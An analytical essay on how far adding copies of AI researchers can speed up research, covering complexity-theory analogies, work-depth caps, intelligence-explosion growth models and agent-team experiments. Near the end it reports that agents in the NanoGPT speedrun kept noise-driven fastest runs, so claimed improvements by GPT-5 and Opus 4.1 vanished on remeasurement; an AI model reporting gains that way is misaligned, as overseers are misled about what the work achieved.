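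In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agent teams of various sizes built web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, while total tokens kept rising as teams grew. An agent writes its tokens one after another, so if all the agents work at the same time, tokens per agent roughly indicate how long the job takes. By that measure, adding agents beyond about eight gives the others more reading and writing than it saves them. In the earlier example of adding 1,024 numbers with slow communication, eight workers likewise finished sooner than sixteen.

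### From benchmark tasks to research

The average trial in Kim and colleagues' study used 4,800 tokens, or a few thousand words. In a task that short, explaining part of it to another agent can take as long as doing it. In a project that lasts for months, one explanation can support weeks of work, so teams may lose much less to coordination than they do in these benchmarks. A long project may also contain a much longer chain of results that must be obtained in order, which an experiment of a few thousand words can't show.

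Benchmarks fix the question and usually the permitted moves. An agent planning in Minecraft can't invent a recipe that skips a step, and a model in the network puzzle can't ask for a map. Researchers can change both the question and the moves, so the experiments are better evidence of the depth of particular methods than of the depth of a research goal.

The teams are also far too small to show whether a million researchers would finish much sooner than a thousand. Liu and colleagues call for experiments that run real tasks with different mixtures of serial and parallel computation, to find out how serial the tasks are in practice. The equivalent experiment for research would be to give the same open problem to groups of very different sizes, with computing power in proportion to group size, and record how long each group takes.

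## Is research like a P-complete problem?

Nobody has given the same open problem to a thousand AI researchers and to a million, so the claim that research can't be divided still relies on a comparison with problems such as evaluating a deep circuit. The comparison is easier to test as an explicit argument, which needs six premises besides the assumption that NC differs from P.

1. A research goal is one case of a problem that comes in ever larger sizes.
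2. Researchers know the procedure, and the difficulty lies in carrying it out.
3. Every route to the goal goes through the same intermediate results.
4. Only an exact answer will do.
5. Research goals are among the hard cases of their problem.
6. There are far too few copies to try every possibility at once.

Even if all six premises hold, they imply only that no realistic number of copies can reach such goals in polylogarithmic time. This doesn't rule out large speedups, since evaluating wide circuits is P-complete and parallelism can still make it a million times faster. Most of the premises are also doubtful. *Complexity no Bar to AI* tests the related argument that AI will stay weak because the problems it faces are intractable. It does so in the same way, and several of its objections apply here too.

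### One goal belongs to many families

P-completeness describes how computing time grows as inputs get larger, so it doesn't apply to a single question. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that perfect chess on a board of *n* by *n* squares takes time exponential in *n*. Ordinary chess has one board size and finitely many positions, so in theory a player could look up the best move for every position in a table, though nobody could build that table.

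Aaronson makes the same point about conversation in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. He assumes that 10^20 bits of conversation are more than enough for one person to decide whether another is conscious. A table with a suitable reply for every possible conversation of that length would be finite, though too large to fit in the observed universe. A research goal needs only one entry in such a table. For example, a drug's formula fits on one line, and a program can print it in very few steps.

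A research goal belongs to many families of similar problems, and their complexities can differ, so someone defending the analogy can't simply use the complexity of the goal's family. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is about whether *x*^*n* + *y*^*n* = *z*^*n* has a solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. For equations of this form, the question now takes no work to answer, because Wiles proved that the answer is always no. But Yuri Matiyasevich showed in 1970 that no algorithm can answer it for all polynomial equations in whole numbers. Knowing either fact would not have let a mathematician in 1980 predict how long the proof would take to find, or how many people could share the work.

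Theorists can sometimes prove limits for inputs of one fixed size. Aaronson cites one such bound, by Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer, on the number of gates in a circuit. But the bound applies to a circuit that must handle every input of that size, whereas a circuit for a single input only has to output a constant.

The analogy works better if it ignores how work and depth grow with problem size and considers a single project. Work is then the total number of steps in the project, and depth is the number of steps in the longest chain that must be done in order. Depth depends on what the researchers already know. For example, anyone who knows the secret primes in a time-lock puzzle can skip nearly all the squarings. The premise that research is inherently sequential therefore becomes a claim that every method anyone could find, starting from today's knowledge, contains a long chain of dependent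 steps. That may be true of some goals, but a catalogue of P-complete problems is not evidence for it.

### Research is often a search

Unlike someone evaluating a circuit, researchers often don't know what to do next, though they may recognise a solution when they see one. The class *NP* consists of the yes/no questions for which one can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, however hard it is to find.

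A good example is bounded proof search, the problem of deciding whether a statement can be proved from given axioms in at most *n* symbols. Kurt Gödel raised this problem in a letter to John von Neumann in 1956. If each symbol is one bit, a computer could check all 2^*n* strings to see whether any is a proof. For *n* = 1,000, as Aaronson remarks, the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before the computer finished. The problem is *NP-complete*, meaning every problem in NP has a polynomial-time translation into it. Nearly all theorists believe that no polynomial-time method exists.

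Many copies of an AI researcher can share the work of checking a formal proof. Each line must follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule, and those lines are already written down, so the copies can check different lines at the same time. They can also check different proofs in parallel, so trying every proof takes an enormous amount of work but has very little depth.

Suppose that finding a proof means making a series of binary choices, and that each copy can check a million complete series per second.

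| Copies | Time to check every series of 60 choices | Choices covered in 13 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,500 years | 40 |
| 1,000 | 37 years | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 13 days | 60 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 19 minutes | 70 |

Going from a thousand copies to a million makes the search a thousand times faster, contrary to the claim that research can't be divided, but it barely extends the search's reach. In the same time, a million copies can search through only about 20 more binary choices than one copy can, however many choices there are in total. With an alphabet of 32 symbols, that adds four symbols to the length of the proof they can find. *Many common problems are NP-hard, and why that matters for AI* describes the same pattern in language models, which give better answers when they use more tokens for thinking. The answers improve with the logarithm of the amount spent, and a user can double that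 amount only so many times before running out of money.

Researchers do better than blind guessing. If they have a 90% chance of getting each choice right, an attempt at 60 choices succeeds about once in 560 tries, compared with once in 10^18 when guessing at random. At 95%, it succeeds about once in 22. Better judgement also makes extra copies more useful. With a 90% chance per choice, there is an even chance that at least one of a thousand independent copies gets through 69 choices, or that at least one of a million gets through about 135. The number of choices still grows only with the logarithm of the number of copies, and copies that share the same blind spots will do worse.

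A better method can save far more time than adding computers. Greenlaw and colleagues open their book with a story about a company that designs an imaginary product. Its competitors must search about 2^100 possible designs, which would take over 10^16 years at a million designs per second, and still over 10^10 years with a million computers. The company has found an algorithm that produces the best design in a month.

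Searches also become much shorter when researchers can check their progress. Suppose they can tell after every ten choices whether the choices so far are right. The 60 choices then split into six stages with 1,024 possibilities each, so the search takes 6,144 checks instead of 10^18. But each stage has to wait for the one before it. About a thousand copies can clear a stage in one round and need six rounds. About a million copies can cover 20 choices at a time and need three. With these checks, going from a thousand copies to a million only doubles the speed.

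Mathematicians prove lemmas and engineers build prototypes because checking a partial result avoids a great deal of searching. This is a better defence of serial research than any comparison with circuits. The chain of results is a by-product of working efficiently, and without it researchers would have to do the searching it avoids.

### Other routes and good-enough answers

A research goal usually specifies only the result, whereas a circuit problem specifies every gate. In 2020, laboratories developed Covid-19 vaccines by several routes at once, using messenger RNA, a harmless virus as a carrier, or killed coronavirus. A setback on one route did not hold up the others. In computing, too, the greedy independent set and Gaussian elimination are P-complete only because a particular procedure is required.

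When a problem has several possible routes to a solution, copies of an AI researcher can save time by trying different routes at once. Suppose ten routes would take one year, two years and so on up to ten, and nobody can tell which is which. A team that picks one at random takes five and a half years on average, while ten teams on different routes have a result after one year. An eleventh team helps only if it thinks of a new route.

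Different routes may still share a step. The first Covid vaccines all needed large trials in people, and those trials had to run until enough volunteers had caught the disease. A defender of the analogy would need to show that every route to the goal, including routes nobody has thought of, contains a long chain of steps. Theorists can rarely show this even for circuits, where they know exactly what counts as a route.

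Problems outside mathematics also rarely demand an exact answer. A circuit's one-bit output is either right or wrong, but in the travelling salesman problem, where the aim is to find the shortest tour of a set of cities, a slightly longer tour is often fine. *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports that people have found the shortest tour of 85,900 cities, and a tour of 1.9 million cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. The problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, and much of that difficulty lies in removing the last fraction of a percent of excess length.

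Sometimes answering a coarser question is enough. Liu and colleagues point out that testing whether a number is prime takes polynomial time, whereas finding its factors remains hard. People can also avoid a hard question by changing the situation. For example, a warehouse robot doesn't need a person's eyesight if the owner puts barcode tags on the floor.

Some research has to be exact. One false step invalidates a proof, and Wiles needed more than a year to repair a gap that a referee found in 1993. Errors also matter more when later work builds on them. If a conclusion depends on 20 results that are each 95% likely to be right, it is sound only about 36% of the time. Approximations are therefore safest at the end of a chain of results, but that is also where they shorten the chain least.

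### Hard cases and typical ones

P-completeness concerns only a problem's worst cases, which may never come up. Worst cases can also be misleading about ordinary computing time. The simplex method for linear programming can take exponential time on specially constructed inputs, yet it is a standard tool because it usually finishes quickly.

For some problems, random inputs are as hard as the hardest ones. Aaronson's example is the discrete logarithm, a problem used in cryptography. But proving this about a problem requires a probability distribution over its inputs, and nobody has one for research goals.

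Selection is a better reason to expect open problems to be harder to divide than problems in general. Thousands of researchers have worked on the famous problems, and they have presumably already solved those that many people could solve by sharing out the work. I would not rely heavily on this argument, because a problem can also stay open for lack of data, money, a good idea or an instrument such as a telescope, and none of these means that solving it takes a long series of dependent steps. Aaronson suggests that selection may also work in the other direction. If finding proofs is so hard in general, mathematicians may have made progress by favouring problems with a special structure that makes them easier.

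### Too few copies to try everything

The last premise is true. A million is about 2^20, and even Earth has only about 2^166 atoms, far too few to search all the proofs of 1,000 bits.

Copies could in principle shorten any chain by guessing every result in it and checking all the links at the same time. Liu and colleagues mention this option for sequences of decisions, but note that the expected number of guesses grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. A million copies can cover every combination of about 20 yes/no results. If a goal requires a chain of thousands of steps, brute-force guessing won't avoid the need to work through it.

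P-completeness can't settle whether the chain exists for a single goal. Three other notions are closer to what people mean when they call research serial.

### Logical depth

The *logical depth* of a single object, such as a fossil or a string of digits, is roughly the number of computational steps in its most plausible history. Bennett (1994) defines it in *Complexity in the Universe* by imagining a computer that runs programs typed at random, so that short programs come up more often than long ones. An object is deep if nearly all its chance of being produced comes from programs that run for a long time. For example, it is *t* steps deep with 20 bits of confidence if programs that finish within *t* steps contribute less than 1/2^20 (about a millionth) of that chance.

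A string of a million zeros is shallow, because a short program prints it quickly. A random string is shallow too, because a program that contains the whole string and prints it is fast, and no other program for it is much shorter. The second million digits of pi may be deep, since no known program for them is both short and fast, but nobody has proved it. Old objects can be shallow too. Bennett would call a billion-year-old rock shallow if a computer could quickly simulate its history.

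Unlike P-completeness, logical depth applies to a single object rather than a family of problems, and it takes into account every way of producing that object. It also obeys a *slow growth law*: a quick process is unlikely to turn shallow objects into a deep one. Copying adds almost no depth, and in Bennett's example, a bottle full of bacteria is only slightly more complex than the single bacterium they came from. If future theories are much deeper than anything people know today, the law implies that reaching them takes a lot of computation.

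But Bennett counts the steps of a single processor, so logical depth is closer to total work than to the length of a chain of dependent steps. A million copies can do a million steps at once. *Natural Complexity, Computational Complexity and Depth* (2011) instead uses *parallel depth*, which counts all the operations done at the same time as one step. A large system can have great logical depth but small parallel depth. Parallel depth is the right quantity for the question about copies, but nobody knows how to calculate it for a scientific theory.

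A result can also have low logical depth even though finding it took a lot of computation. Suppose the smallest counterexample to a conjecture is a 60-bit number, which a computer finds after about 10^18 checks. A program that prints the number is probably shorter than one that states the conjecture and searches for a counterexample. If so, the number is shallow by Bennett's definition.

### Computational irreducibility and rounds of questions

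*Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization* summarises Stephen Wolfram's notion of *computational irreducibility* as the idea that, for many systems, the only way to predict a future state is to simulate the system until it gets there. A standard example is Rule 110, a row of cells that each have one of two states. A cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours, so the rule has only eight cases, yet it can carry out any computation given the right starting row.

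Irreducibility is meant to describe how systems ordinarily behave, not just their worst cases, and it suits research that has to wait for a process to run its course. Agronomists can't see a harvest before the crop has grown, and a developer can't examine a trained model before the training run ends. Faster hardware shortens the wait if the process runs on a computer, but researchers can't make a crop grow faster by working at their desks.

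Taken literally, though, the claim is false even for Rule 110, because the look-up table that speeds up a Turing machine works here too. A table with about a billion entries, one for every pattern of 30 neighbouring cells, would let a computer advance ten steps at a time. The claim must therefore be that no shortcut saves *much*, which is difficult to prove for any particular system. Irregular behaviour doesn't prove it, since repeatedly replacing *s* with 4*s*(1 − *s*) produces values that look random, yet a formula can calculate later values without the steps in between. Irreducibility also concerns only the number of steps, so a million processors could still work in parallel at each step, each updating one cell in a row of a million.

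Unlike the other notions, rounds of questions capture the fact that researchers often lack information, and the limits on rounds have been proved. But those limits assume a fixed list of questions, and an important part of research is finding new questions.

### Hunting for a counterexample

Leonhard Euler conjectured that a fifth power can't be the sum of fewer than five other positive fifth powers. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin refuted him by computer with

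27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5.

NP-like search fits here. There are about 18 million ways to choose four positive whole numbers below 144, if repeats are allowed, and checking one choice gives no information about the next. A thousand copies would each check about 18,000 choices and a million copies would each check about 18, so the million copies would finish about a thousand times sooner.

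The search range grows more slowly than the number of copies, as it does in proof search, but the slowdown is less severe. The number of choices rises with the fourth power of the largest number allowed, so a thousand times as many copies can search numbers up to about 5.6 times as large in the same time, and a million times as many can search numbers up to about 32 times as large. If there is no counterexample, adding copies will not make the search succeed.

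Even here, an idea can help more than a large number of copies. Euler made the same kind of conjecture about fourth powers, and Noam Elkies refuted it in 1988 with numbers of up to eight digits. He used the theory of elliptic curves to work out where to look. Trying every combination up to that size would have taken more than 10^21 checks.

### Tuning a system by experiment

Suppose engineers want to choose the best values for a machine's six settings, and each setting has ten possible values. There are a million combinations, and the engineers can judge one only by trying it. This kind of research is best described as rounds of questions, and irreducibility explains how long each experiment takes.

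How much a larger team helps depends on whether the settings interact. If the best values of the first three settings don't depend on the last three, a team that can run 1,000 experiments at a time needs two rounds. It tries every combination of the first three, keeps the best, and then does the same for the last three. A team that can run a million at a time needs one round, so it is only twice as fast. If every setting affects every other and the results don't help a team choose what to try next, the smaller team may have to try all million combinations, and the larger team can be 1,000 times as fast. Most real systems probably fall between these two cases.

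These speedups come from running more experiments, and it is easier to copy an AI researcher than a laboratory. If the equipment allows only 100 experiments at a time, further copies of the researcher can only plan and analyse. If an experiment takes seven days and its analysis takes one, copies that reduced the analysis time to zero would shorten each round from eight days to seven. They might save more time by choosing better experiments and so needing fewer rounds, but that depends more on their judgement than on their number.

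### Building a theory

Sometimes each result changes the next question. Max Planck found in 1900 that he could explain the light from hot objects if energy came in fixed amounts. In 1913 Niels Bohr explained the colours of light that hydrogen gives off by allowing its electron only certain energies, which raised the question of why it could have only those. Louis de Broglie proposed in 1924 that electrons behave like waves, and two years later Erwin Schrödinger derived Bohr's energies from an equation for those waves. Nobody could have set out to find Schrödinger's equation in 1900, because nobody had yet suggested that electrons behave like waves.

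Parallel depth fits research best, and pointer chasing is the closest to an exact model of it. Even pointer chasing is too simple, since its table lists every possible next entry from the start. Bounded proof search is a poor model because it takes the axioms as given. Gödel wrote that a fast method for it would replace the mathematician's effort on yes-or-no questions "apart from the postulation of axioms", and much of the work on quantum theory lay in finding out what to postulate.

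The chain was probably not as rigid as it looks in retrospect. Werner Heisenberg reached an equivalent theory in 1925 without using de Broglie's waves. A thousand AI researchers could also have explored more ideas at each stage than the few dozen physicists who worked on the problem, and might have got through the stages much faster.

A million copies would have added less here than in the six-stage search, where the larger group was twice as fast only because it could list a stage's possible outcomes before finishing the stage. When nobody can list the outcomes in advance, extra copies can only search harder for the next idea. That helps if the idea is rare, but hardly at all if a thousand copies would have found it quickly anyway.

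## What the analogy implies for caps on speedup

If a research goal needs a long chain of sequential steps, the length of the chain caps how much extra copies of an AI researcher can speed up the project. The cap depends only on the project's total work, its depth (the length of that chain), and the number of researchers already on it.

### A programme of 10,000 researcher-days

A research programme with 10,000 researcher-days of work and a depth of 500 days takes at least 500 days, no matter how many researchers work on it. By Brent's bound, *p* researchers need at most 10,000/*p* + 500 days.

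| Researchers at the start | Days needed | Largest further speedup from more copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 20 |
| 10 | 1,000 to 1,500 | 3 |
| 100 | 500 to 600 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 500 to 510 | 1.02 |

A developer that starts with ten researchers can speed up its work at most threefold by adding copies. One that starts with 1,000 can save at most 10 of 510 days, or about 2%, even if it adds a million copies.

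In general, adding copies can speed up a team of *p* researchers by a factor of at most 1 + *W*/(*pD*), where *W* is the programme's work and *D* is its depth. In the example, *W*/*D* is 20. To get a tenfold speedup from copies alone, a developer with 1,000 researchers needs a programme whose work is at least 9,000 times its depth. Soares's toy model has a ratio of 40 at best, and nobody has measured this ratio for a real programme.

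The ratio of work to depth is much larger for a whole company than for one project. Suppose the developer has 1,000 separate programmes, each with 10,000 researcher-days of work and a depth of 500 days. The total work is 10 million researcher-days, but the depth is still 500 days, so 1,000 researchers need between 10,000 and 10,500 days. Adding more copies can speed up the work by a factor of up to 21. The cap is tight only for a developer that cares about just one goal, or whose goals all depend on the same result.

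### Faster thinking and shorter chains

Now suppose the researchers think ten times as fast, but 200 of the 500 days on the chain are experiment time, which doesn't shrink. The other 300 days become 30, so the minimum time falls from 500 days to 230. It can't fall below 200 days, however fast the researchers think.

Experiments' share of the chain varies widely. *Athanor* (2026) describes a 104-hour campaign in which AI agents did research on post-training, the later stages of training a language model. The agents spent 3.6% of their session time reasoning and 87% waiting for jobs to finish, so infinitely fast reasoning would have saved almost no time. A training job and a full evaluation together took about two hours, so the campaign had room for about 50 such rounds in a row, however many agents took part.

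The agents in *AutoScientists* (2026) ran experiments that each needed only a few minutes of training. Going from one GPU to four cut the time per experiment by a factor of only 2.18, because the agents' reasoning and file reads and writes took as long as before. Faster agents would have cut the time per experiment further.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) draws the same distinction between whole fields. It predicts that abundant AI labour will speed up mathematics and computer science more than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

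The figure of 230 days also holds only if no other chain becomes the longest. Suppose the programme has a second chain, with 350 days of experiments and 50 of thinking. At first it takes 400 days, which doesn't affect the programme's minimum length because the main chain takes 500. With tenfold faster thinking, the second chain takes 355 days, so the programme can't finish sooner than that. As thinking gets faster, the chains with the most experiment time tend to determine the programme's minimum length.

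So far the steps themselves have stayed the same. But suppose the chain has ten stages, each with 30 days of thinking and 20 days of experiments, and four of the stages turn out to be unnecessary. They may have been dead ends that researchers with better judgement would have avoided, or somebody may find a method that doesn't need them.

| Change | Shortest possible time |
|---|---|
| None | 500 days |
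| Any number of extra copies | 500 days |
| Thinking ten times as fast | 230 days |
| Four of the ten stages avoided | 300 days |
| Faster thinking and four stages avoided | 138 days |

The cap on speedup from adding copies therefore doesn't limit the speedup from faster serial work, better judgement or new methods. I think it doesn't quite limit the speedup from copies either, because copies can search for new methods. A thousand researchers supply 500,000 researcher-days in 500 days, and the original plan uses only 10,000 of them. The rest could go into searching for a way to avoid the chain of sequential steps. It's unclear whether the researchers would find one, but the calculation doesn't rule it out, because it takes the list of steps as given.

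### Trammell's ceiling on usable research effort

Economists model whole fields rather than single projects. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is an example. It argues that once AI automates AI research, a feedback loop of better AI doing better research could overcome diminishing returns. An *intelligence explosion* is the resulting acceleration, with years of AI progress happening in months or less. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write the usual equation as

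d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − *β*) · *E*^*λ*.

Here *A* is the quality of AI software, *E* is the effective amount of research labour, and *β* describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent on *E* is *λ*, so each doubling of *E* multiplies the speed of progress by 2^*λ*, no matter how many researchers there already are.

The usual models differ here from any account based on depth. Chan and colleagues set *λ* to 1.40, an average over three areas of AI research. With that value, going from a thousand researchers to a million would make progress about 16,000 times faster. In the programme with a 500-day chain, the same increase saves at most 2% of the time. They acknowledge that the equation breaks down for very large workforces, because it implies that infinite labour would give infinite progress in finite time, whereas some problems must be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

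Trammell tries to repair the equation in *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (July 2026). In his model, effective research effort is the lesser of the raw input, such as the number of researchers, and *parallelization technology*. The second term covers whatever lets people or AIs divide the work, carry it out together and combine the results. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, so more engineers could do something useful.

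Work and depth give a limit of the same form, because *p* researchers are at most *p* or *W*/*D* times as fast as one, whichever is smaller. In the 500-day programme, a thousand researchers are at most 20 times as fast as one. *W*/*D* is fixed for a given plan, while Trammell's ceiling rises as tools improve, and what matters for growth is how quickly it rises.

Suppose that AI technology has improved fourfold, that keeping up the original pace now takes four times as much research effort, and that the raw effort available has grown sixteenfold. These numbers are invented, but the three cases are Trammell's.

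| Growth in parallelization technology | Growth in usable effort | Pace compared with the start | If this continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-fold or more | 16-fold | 4 times as fast | An explosion, as in the usual models |
| 8-fold | 8-fold | Twice as fast | A slower explosion |
| 4-fold | 4-fold | The same | Steady exponential growth |

The pace can still jump once in the last case. AI researchers are probably much easier to coordinate than people, so automation might triple the usable effort at once. If the equation is linear in usable effort, as in this example, progress would then become three times as fast and stay at that speed.

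Trammell doesn't claim that the ceiling will prevent or even delay an explosion. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually mattered more, and that the value of the missing parameter is an empirical question people have barely studied.

A software change in *CompoundingKernel* (2026) illustrates what raising the ceiling can look like. The system ran more than a thousand agent sessions at once to write faster programs for GPUs. Early on, about five requests were waiting for each GPU, yet the GPUs were busy only about 13% of the time, because each request reserved one while it was still doing other things. A restart with several changes, including moving that preparation out of the reserved time, raised the number of programs evaluated per hour 3.6-fold on the same GPUs. More agents would probably just have lengthened the queue. (The system's developers had not tested this by varying the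 number of agents, and some of the gain came from other progress between the two measurements.)

### The case for the usual assumption

In an online discussion, one modeller defended the assumption that each doubling of researchers brings the same gain. Most of the extra "researchers" in his model represent better researchers rather than more of them. For example, a modest rise in ability might be worth tripling the number of researchers, which might make progress 1.5 times as fast. If each further rise in ability brings the same gain, the speed of progress is multiplied by 1.5 each time. The model's count of parallel copies becomes absurdly large, but it mostly represents greater ability. He accepts that the assumption is unrealistic for literal copies and hopes that two unrealistic assumptions roughly cancel out.

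This is a fair answer to the objection that no company could use a trillion copies. But it depends on ability continuing to rise, so the point about copies still stands. The size of the gain is also very uncertain. If tripling the number of researchers makes progress 1.5 times as fast, going from a thousand to a million makes it 13 times as fast, not 16,000 times.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) includes a separate parameter for diminishing returns to parallel labour. This is better than leaving them out, but the parameter doesn't cap the speedup. Even if each doubling of parallel labour adds only 10% to research speed, enough doublings can produce any speedup.

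### How Chan and colleagues weigh the frictions

Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could slow an intelligence explosion: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time. They include the limits of parallelization under diminishing returns, because additional researchers may duplicate one another's work or find the most valuable research hard to divide.

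They conclude that diminishing returns probably wouldn't prevent an explosion. If *r*, which is *λ* divided by *β*, exceeds 1, growth in the workforce outpaces the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The central estimates of *r* for the three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, although two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1. If *r* stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed progress, they calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

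In that calculation, the workforce doubles about 8.5 times, or grows roughly 360-fold. Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer today has enough computing power to run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Together, these figures give an effective workforce of about seven billion. Part of that total would reflect greater ability rather than more researchers, but the calculation still depends on returns measured on historical research communities holding at that scale. It leaves open whether a company could find separate, useful work for them all. Chan and colleagues cite Trammell on this point in their supplement, and I would give it more weight than they do.

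They say there is no direct evidence on how much time-intensive processes could hold back progress. Their main example is the training run, which can take three months or more. They cite an estimate that software improvements double the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. At ten times that pace, efficiency would double almost 27 times a year. If each generation of AI had to wait for a three-month run to finish, there would be four generations a year, and each would need to be about 100 times as efficient as the last to keep up that pace.

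The length of a training run isn't a firm limit on speedup, because developers have two ways around it. They can keep improving one model through post-training instead of starting again. They can also train more efficiently, and a tenfold gain in efficiency would let them reach the same level of ability in nine days instead of 90. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either workaround can go. They suggest that governments consider requiring AI companies to report how much training runs and experiments delay their work, which would replace some of the guesswork about sequential depth with records.

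### Progress against the number of agents

Trammell proposes an experiment to measure the ceiling on speedup. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and the same amount of time, and record how far each group gets. At some group size, extra agents will mostly repeat what others are doing. Researchers could then test whether better coordination tools change that size.

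The experiment has to separate two reasons why a larger group might make less progress per agent. Its members may interfere with one another, or the group may have made the easy improvements sooner and moved on to harder ones, which would slow down a single researcher just as much. Comparing groups that put in the same total hours helps. If ten agents get further in ten days than a hundred do in one, the larger group's shortfall comes from working in parallel.

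Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to this in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They had agents based on a 27-billion-parameter model work for 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, from speeding up GPU programs to formalising a mathematical proof. A computer could score every attempt, and only the best one counted.

Independent agents showed diminishing returns, with 50 achieving between 81% and 100% of the improvement that 100 achieved. Putting them all in one team with a shared forum worked no better at large sizes. On all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried it, a team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64. Ten separate teams of ten did best on most tasks. On average they scored 27% higher than 100 independent agents, and on the proof their best score was 54.8 out of 100, compared with 19.0.

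Wang and colleagues explain the slow gains from independent agents with a standard result in statistics. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of *N* attempts lies roughly √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations above the average when *N* is large. The best of a thousand attempts is about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the best of a million is only about 4.9.

None of this requires the task to have a long chain of dependent steps, and one of the reported comparisons is even evidence against such a chain. On a machine-learning task, doubling an agent's session from 6 hours to 12 raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents that shared their findings for 6 hours, at the same total cost, raised it by 5.4 points. If a long chain of steps had been the obstacle, the longer session should have helped more. The lone agents had apparently run out of ideas instead.

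*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) found similar plateaus. Running four agents in parallel helped on three of four tasks, but not on training a small language model. Teams that talked to each other also stalled, and giving one of them 30 more proposals per agent improved its result by only 1.4%. On another task, a team that periodically discarded its sessions finished 15% ahead of agents that kept theirs. This again suggests that the agents were stuck on their earlier ideas, since discarding a session can't remove a step that the task requires.

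Other measurements are weaker evidence about the ceiling. The ten agents in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) completed 74% to 80% of the trials that perfect tenfold parallelism would have allowed. That is good evidence about throughput, but throughput can overstate research progress because ten agents can run ten trials of much the same idea. *AIRA_2* (2026) measured the performance of one, two, four and eight agents over as much as 72 hours and fitted a formula to the results. The formula assumes diminishing returns, so a good fit can't show whether a hard ceiling exists. Results from at most eight agents are also weak evidence about how a million would perform.

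### The NanoGPT speedrun

Trammell suggests the NanoGPT speedrun as a test problem. In this public contest, entrants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, studied the contest (METR, 2026) but compared spending on people with spending on agents and didn't vary the number of agents.

METR estimates from interviews with two frequent contributors that each 1% improvement takes people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour. It then let agents continue from the March 2026 record, a training time of about 86 seconds. The agents were cheaper than people for small improvements, but once a run's cost passed a threshold between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model, people would have achieved more for the same money.

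METR's explanation for why running a successful agent twice doesn't double the gain is that an agent may be able to find only certain kinds of improvement. Once it has found them, a second copy with the same limits has nothing left to find, although people can still make progress. The result looks the same as when a task can't be divided. Testing a more varied group of agents would distinguish the two cases, because variety would overcome the limits the copies share but wouldn't remove the need to do dependent steps in order.

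The runs also showed a problem that gets worse with more agents. Training times vary by chance, so an agent that tries many changes and keeps the fastest result will seem to have sped up training even if none of the changes works. For two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, the whole improvement disappeared when METR measured their final programs again. Anyone running a test with a million agents would have to check the winners very carefully.

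### Whether past improvements had to come in order

Trammell's paper also suggests checking which past improvements depended on others. Two improvements are *separable* if each works without the other, in which case different people could have found them at the same time.

Suppose the original program takes 100 seconds. It takes 90 with only the first change and 80 with only the second. If it takes 72 with both, each change saves the same proportion with or without the other, so they are separable. If the second change instead saves nothing alone but 20% once the first is in place, it probably had to come later. Repeating this test for dozens of records would give a graph of which improvements depended on which. The number of improvements divided by the length of the longest chain in the graph would be a rough estimate of *W*/*D* for a real piece of research. For example, sixty improvements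 with a longest chain of six would give a ratio of ten.

I know of no published result from such a test. Any result would need careful interpretation, because code shows what works but not how anyone thought of it. Two changes may work separately even though someone thought of the second only after seeing the first. The opposite mistake is also possible, because people sometimes work out how to use a result before anyone has it, as mathematicians did with Fermat's Last Theorem.

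The contest also suits parallel work unusually well because each run takes less than two minutes. Researchers can try an idea and build on the result hundreds of times a day, whereas a developer whose largest training runs take three months gets about four such results a year. Even if every improvement to NanoGPT proved separable, the developer could not infer from this how much its extra researchers could achieve while they wait for a run to finish.
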